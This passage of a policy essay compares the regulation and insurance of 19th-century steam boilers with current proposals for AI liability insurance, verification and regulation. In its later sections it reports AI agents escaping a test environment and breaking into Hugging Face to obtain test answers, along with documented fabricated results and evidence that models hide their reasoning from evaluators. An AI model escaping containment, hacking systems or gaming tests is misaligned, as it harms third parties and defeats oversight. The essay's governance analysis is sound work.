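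Lindsey argues that the 1838 Act failed because it was vague and that the 1852 Act worked better because it was detailed. He treats the Sultana disaster as a sign that local enforcement was too weak, and the central service of 1871 as the solution. By then the law governed how people used steamboats as well as how they built them. He concludes that AI law needs specific rules, a central expert body and control of use as well as design.

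The evidence for specific rules is fairly good, since explosions fell after the 1852 Act but not after the 1838 Act. But the 1852 Act also put inspectors on the government payroll and licensed engineers, so the drop may not be due to its precise wording. Langlois and colleagues think the hydrostatic tests were especially important. The case for central control is weaker, because their data end in 1860 and cannot show what the 1871 Act achieved. They also date the Steamboat Inspection Service to 1852. If some kind of federal service already existed then, the contrast with 1871 is less sharp than Lindsey suggests.

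Lindsey thinks SB 1047 repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving crucial technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models. This is hard to reconcile with his praise for the 1871 Act, which also let an agency write safety rules. The 1838 law left the details to judges who knew little about steam and to inspectors who each decided alone what was safe. Delegating to a competent body is different, so the objection to SB 1047 should be about whether its board would have been competent and independent, a question Lindsey does raise elsewhere in the article.

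Lindsey is more convincing about the bill's threshold. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computer operations and cost more than $100 million. He cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training on that scale would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Starting in 2027, the agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could not have lowered the dollar figure, so increasingly powerful models would have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper. An earlier draft had also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause under political pressure.

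His other warning about rigid rules comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone with a red flag to walk ahead. Parliament wrote these rules for steam engines of up to fourteen tons, but they also applied to light motor cars until 1896.

Lindsey wants rules that are exact and easy to change. The ASME committee tried to provide both through precise formulas and a permanent body to revise them, but his steamboat history ends in 1871 and doesn't cover the Code, Hartford, or land boilers, which never came under a single federal regulator.

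### Did inspection help steam to spread?

Davi Ottenheimer starts from land boilers and concludes instead that inspection makes a technology spread faster. In *No Brakes, No Speed*, a post on his blog flyingpenguin, he complains that a podcast wrongly presented him as wanting to slow AI down. He argues that explosions destroyed capital and public trust, while inspection let factory owners, insurers and towns trust boilers they had not built themselves, and that steam power then "scaled after the regulation code".

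Ottenheimer wants the same for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Under his proposal, no one could deploy an agent until an independent certifier had approved its containment and monitoring, and the certificate would need renewing. He points to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' systems. He says every cautious customer now has to run its own audit, whereas one certificate could serve them all.

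The record contradicts his claim about timing, since steam clearly did not need effective regulation to spread. The United States had some 100,000 boilers by 1890, seventeen years before Massachusetts passed its inspection act and a quarter of a century before the ASME Code. On the western rivers, by the estimates Langlois and colleagues use, passenger travel more than doubled in the eight years before 1852, from 638 million to 1,420 million miles. It grew by only 37 per cent in the eight years after the 1852 Act, the first to make boilers safer. Railways may well explain the slowdown, so this doesn't show that regulation held steamboats back.

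Hartford insured the Brockton boiler, and an independent inspector had wrongly certified it as safe less than three months before it exploded. Brockton is therefore also a poor example for flyingpenguin, which presents the boiler as a system known to be weaker, from an age of self-certification.

Ottenheimer also says, without giving a source, that Hartford's inspected boilers failed at a fraction of the usual rate. The best comparison of inspected and uninspected boilers is British, and careful owners may account for part of the difference. Fitch claims that inspection brought a "declining loss ratio", meaning that insured losses fell relative to premiums, but he was an underwriter and offers no uninsured group for comparison.

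The evidence better supports the narrower claim that regulation can help a market when it replaces many conflicting demands or lifts a ban. Many states accepted the National Board's single factory inspection, which is close to what Ottenheimer wants in place of duplicate audits. The French standard allowed boilers into cities. In other cases, regulation may hurt a market. Leveson reports that critics blamed strict British rules, including insulation requirements they considered excessive, for Britain's slower adoption of high-voltage electricity compared with the United States. British engineers replied that the rules prevented fires and injuries.

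### The insurance argument

Trout makes the fullest case for insurers as safety regulators in his work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The case studies in his article's appendix cover cyber risks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, not boilers, but his framework helps in deciding when the example of boiler insurance should apply to AI.

According to Trout, one reason uninsured companies take too little care is that they can be judgment-proof, meaning they could do more damage than they could pay for. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million, because it can lose no more than it has. A precaution that costs $50 million and halves the risk would save society $100 million but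 the company only $5 million, so a company that looked only at its own losses would not pay for it.

An insurer that covered the full $20 billion would have to charge at least $200 million a year. If it could verify the precaution, it could cut the premium by $100 million, and the company would then gain by spending the $50 million. But no company would voluntarily pay $200 million to insure itself against an expected loss of $10 million, which is one reason a law might have to require the insurance.

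Trout finds other distortions in frontier AI, such as a race for market share and overconfident founders. He also argues that safety research has large upfront costs and benefits competitors who didn't pay for it. Competition does less to correct these problems when the victims are not customers, so he thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

Whether insurers realise that potential depends on the kind of risk, the customers, the insurers and the structure of the market. Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, the cover would come from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would bar pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them. He thinks this would work best if the law made one party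 liable for an accident, even without proof of fault.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported his research, and he states that his employer did not fund it. The company also developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, much as Hartford once wrote boiler standards alongside its insurance policies.

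The boiler history only partly supports Trout's proposal. Poor steamboat owners were judgment-proof in this sense, and victims seldom sued them. But according to Fitch, Hartford's early policies covered only the owner's boilers, machinery and buildings, for fixed amounts. Later policies also covered deaths, injuries and other people's property. Hartford's inspections protected workers and neighbours because explosions that could kill them could also wreck the insured plant. An insurer would have no such reason to prevent an AI accident that harmed strangers but left the developer's property intact, unless the policy covered the strangers' losses, so Trout's mandate would have to require that coverage.

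Hartford also had the kind of monopoly that Trout recommends. Fitch notes that it was the only boiler insurer in the United States for seventeen years, until 1883, yet American boilers still exploded far more often than British ones, which several competing companies insured. The comparison isn't decisive, because Hartford's customers bought insurance voluntarily and Trout would make it compulsory. But it suggests that the mandate would matter more than the monopoly.

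In March 2026 Hartford's successor, HSB, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses. These customers resemble the owners of factory boilers much more than they resemble the few giant developers in Trout's plan.

### Public and private lessons

These writers draw different lessons partly because they focus on different parts of the history. Lindsey discusses riverboats, for which Congress made the rules and eventually ran the inspections, and he favors a central public regulator. Ottenheimer discusses boilers on land and praises a system that grew "without any federal leadership", although he still wants certification to be compulsory. Leveson hoped that a profession could raise its own standards and keep the government out. An advocate of insurance can point to Hartford, which began selling inspections four decades before Massachusetts passed its act.

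California's draft orders of 1916 combined a private society's construction rules and insurers' inspections with the force of state law, so they don't belong entirely to either side.

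## Where AI differs from boilers

### Accident records

Boilers exploded often, one at a time and in public, so insurers could count the explosions and engineers could examine the wreckage. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale insurers fear most, so nobody can estimate from experience how often one will happen.

Smaller failures do leave some record. The Stanford AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent in a year, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by AI agents, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results, as Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (2026). These records are more like Hartford's monthly tables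 of defects than its lists of explosions. They are also incomplete, partly because companies have every reason to hide their failures, as the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff point out in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). And if a criminal uses AI to write malware, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose to fill the gap with invented accidents. Their model is the federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers suddenly faced a risk with almost no history. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario. Insurers estimate the total loss and how much of it they and the government would each pay. A third party combines the answers and passes them on anonymously. Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the programme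 have had to take part. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, in which nuclear power plants were attacked, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to run the same exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already know how to estimate the losses from a cyberattack or an epidemic, whether or not AI caused it, and that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger others, so the exercise might have to grow until it looked little like the original.

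A bigger limitation is that the exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. A $240 billion disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $240 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to $2.4 million.

Insurers have sometimes estimated the chances of rare accidents well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that in the 1970s nuclear insurers put serious incidents at about one in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government estimate at the time was one in 20,000. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and nuclear insurers could soon check their estimate because a hundred reactors accumulate 400 years of operation in four years.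 Frontier AI has only a few developers and no obvious equivalent of the reactor-year to count.

### What an inspector can measure

The ASME Code's pressure formula relied on measurable quantities, such as the thickness of the plate. AI has no agreed quantity of that kind.

In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had rated as low the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a little like passing a boiler because the fire is still small, without knowing how strong the plate is.

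Inspection may also be getting harder. Evaluators have relied on reading the reasoning that AI models write out, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these models, reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The institute did not think other methods could fully replace reading it yet.

Those who favour insurance reply that insurers have plenty to measure. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests basing premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely a developer deploys its models. Trout adds that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

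Computing power and deployment give some indication of how much damage a model could do, but little of how likely it is to do it. Tests are a better guide to that likelihood, but they can go wrong in ways that a hydrostatic test cannot. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to steal the answers to a test, so a high score might have shown only that they had cheated. CSIS cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk" when developers restrict access to their most dangerous models.

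Boiler inspectors could not see every defect either, including the crack in the Brockton boiler. For large new boilers, the Code forbade the kind of joint that had hidden the crack. A similar rule for AI might forbid models whose behaviour evaluators cannot check, but regulators would first have to agree on what counts as checking it.

### Failures that happen together

A boiler explosion usually destroyed one site. The same AI model can run in thousands of businesses at once, and a fault in it may affect them all.

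The difference matters to an insurer even if the average loss is the same. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of exploding in a year, roughly the American rate in the 1880s. It should expect about 20 explosions a year. If they are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 4.5, so most years will have between 11 and 29. The insurer can set a premium for that and keep a modest reserve. Suppose instead that 10,000 customers use one AI model with a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a fault that harms all of them. The average is still 20 losses a year, but the insurer would typically go centuries without a claim and then face 10,000 in a single year. Insuring more users of the same model would only increase the number of claims in that year.

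Real AI failures would fall somewhere between these extremes, since customers use different models for different things. Insurers are still worried. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Governments have intervened in risks like this before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did so for nuclear accidents, and the terrorism programme shares insured losses up to $100 billion a year. Weil suggests that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe, all of them should pay part of the cost, much as American reactor owners do. This would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover a loss of that size.

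CSIS thinks the nuclear model would need a lot of changes to fit AI. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while businesses use AI models in millions of processes.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct every copy at once, whereas the Code let old lap-seam boilers stay in service for years. A developer cannot do this for copies that users have downloaded.

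### The experience of cyber insurance

Boiler insurers spent about half their premiums on inspection. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers would do anything similar, because cyber insurers did not.

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the cyber insurance market grow, in the hope that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward customers who took them. The market grew, but most insurers never found a good way to check a customer's security and relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount. A wave of ransomware claims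 in 2019 and 2020 then surprised them, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff give two more reasons why cyber insurers learned so little. Customers and brokers pressed for light inspections, and a customer who disliked a strict one could switch insurers. The lawyers whom insurers supplied after an incident sometimes preferred not to record what had gone wrong, in case a court saw the record. Hartford, by contrast, published what its inspectors found.

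British boiler insurers competed and most still inspected, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. It probably mattered more that an inspector could learn a lot by visiting a boiler. If so, the prospects for AI insurance depend heavily on better ways to test models.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on a few precautions they should require. He also argues that crude premiums still do some good, because a company that does more business with AI pays more. That gives it a reason to do less of that business, but not to do the same amount more carefully.

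For now, many insurers would rather avoid the risk. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG says it has no plans to. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) attributes the reluctance to poor data and the fear of very large losses. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

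An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage has no financial reason to inspect it. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should themselves require audits, tests and incident reports, and start before they know exactly which rules work.

### Who should hire the inspector?

Another proposal would separate inspection from insurance. The government would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify that AI developers meet them. Supporters argue that these bodies would understand the technology better than a government agency would, and that competition would keep their methods up to date.

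The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five licensed verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed.

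Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient, and a developer could shop around for the most lenient one. He compares such verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but to identify lax verifiers it would need the expertise it was trying to hire.

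The steamboat inspectors of 1838 support his worry, since their only pay was a fee from the owner whose boat they inspected.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. The insurer could employ the same experts a verifier would, or hire an independent firm, but it would lose money if they were wrong. He says insurers did this for boilers, and that fire insurers did it for electricity when they backed the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want it to be safe. An AI accident, however, may hurt people who never chose to use the model.

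Weil's argument is strongest for harms that happen fairly often. A careless insurer that covers a developer with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a very large loss has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without paying for one. By then it may have taken customers from a more careful rival by charging less. Weil accepts that premiums will not properly reflect extreme risks, partly because an extreme loss would bankrupt the insurer. He wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. He also expects precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and monitoring, to make extreme losses less likely.

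A financial stake does not guarantee a good inspection. Hartford insured the Brockton boiler and still passed it, and one of its executives helped McDonnell & Miller against Hydrolevel.

CSIS supports licensed verifiers because insurers need someone to tell them what is happening inside an AI company. The proposals for verification and insurance are therefore compatible. An insurer could choose the verifier that examines the developer and pay for the verifier's mistakes.

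### Fifty years or a few months

AI developers replace their leading models within months, while nearly fifty years passed between the founding of Hartford and the publication of the ASME Code. Even cyber insurance, a more recent example, took about 20 years to become mainstream.

Weil answers that insurers would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time, as they do for many other companies. The existing policy would cover small updates, while a major new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment. ASME similarly set up a permanent committee to revise the Code. Weil's approach would keep the paperwork current, but it would not produce evidence any faster. Lessons from one AI model may not apply to its successor, whereas boiler inspectors could use what they had learned from old boilers for decades.

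Regulators don't always have to wait for accidents, though. France set boiler standards before any boiler had exploded there. According to Carpenter and his co-authors, the announcement in April 2026 of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, led other AI companies to tighten restrictions on their own models. It also led some opponents of regulation to consider requiring approval before models are released.

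Rules passed early can also be delayed. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but in July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Did an accident lead to standards in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents in a closed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The agents escaped and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Rosanes reports that about 700 agents took part without being told to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the intruder. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. CSIS reports that the intrusion affected no customer data.

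OpenAI quickly brought in investigators from METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI chose the investigators itself, but METR took no payment. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure, though no law required the investigation or the pause.

Insurers responded mainly by excluding the risk, which they had already begun to do. On 10 July, 11 days before OpenAI's admission, the company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. After the breach, a group of security officers advised companies to check how their policies defined a "user", because a definition limited to staff and contractors might leave out a rogue agent. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100 million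 worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

Some of the rules that appeared that summer were already in development. The FRONTIER Act grew out of an earlier draft bill. In early August the White House and four AI companies discussed a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, but *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) traces the scheme to an executive order of 2 June.

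The White House accord of 29 September is a better candidate. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent auditor to check that they worked, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

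In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor and announce when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

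The companies also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", which sounds very much like the Hugging Face breach. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as one reason the administration was under scrutiny. Neither it, NPR nor Stan says that the breach caused the accord. Other pressures at the time included public opposition to data centres and an election in November. The breach probably helped bring about the accord, but the evidence is circumstantial.

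The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, about as long as Congress took to pass the first Steamboat Act after the Moselle exploded in 1838. That Act never defined "safe", and the accord has a similar weakness, because the minimum standards due in January are internal and six companies could end up with six different sets. The companies also hire their own auditors, which is Weil's objection to verifiers, and the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". When states made boiler standards law, ASME had already written a single text for them to adopt.
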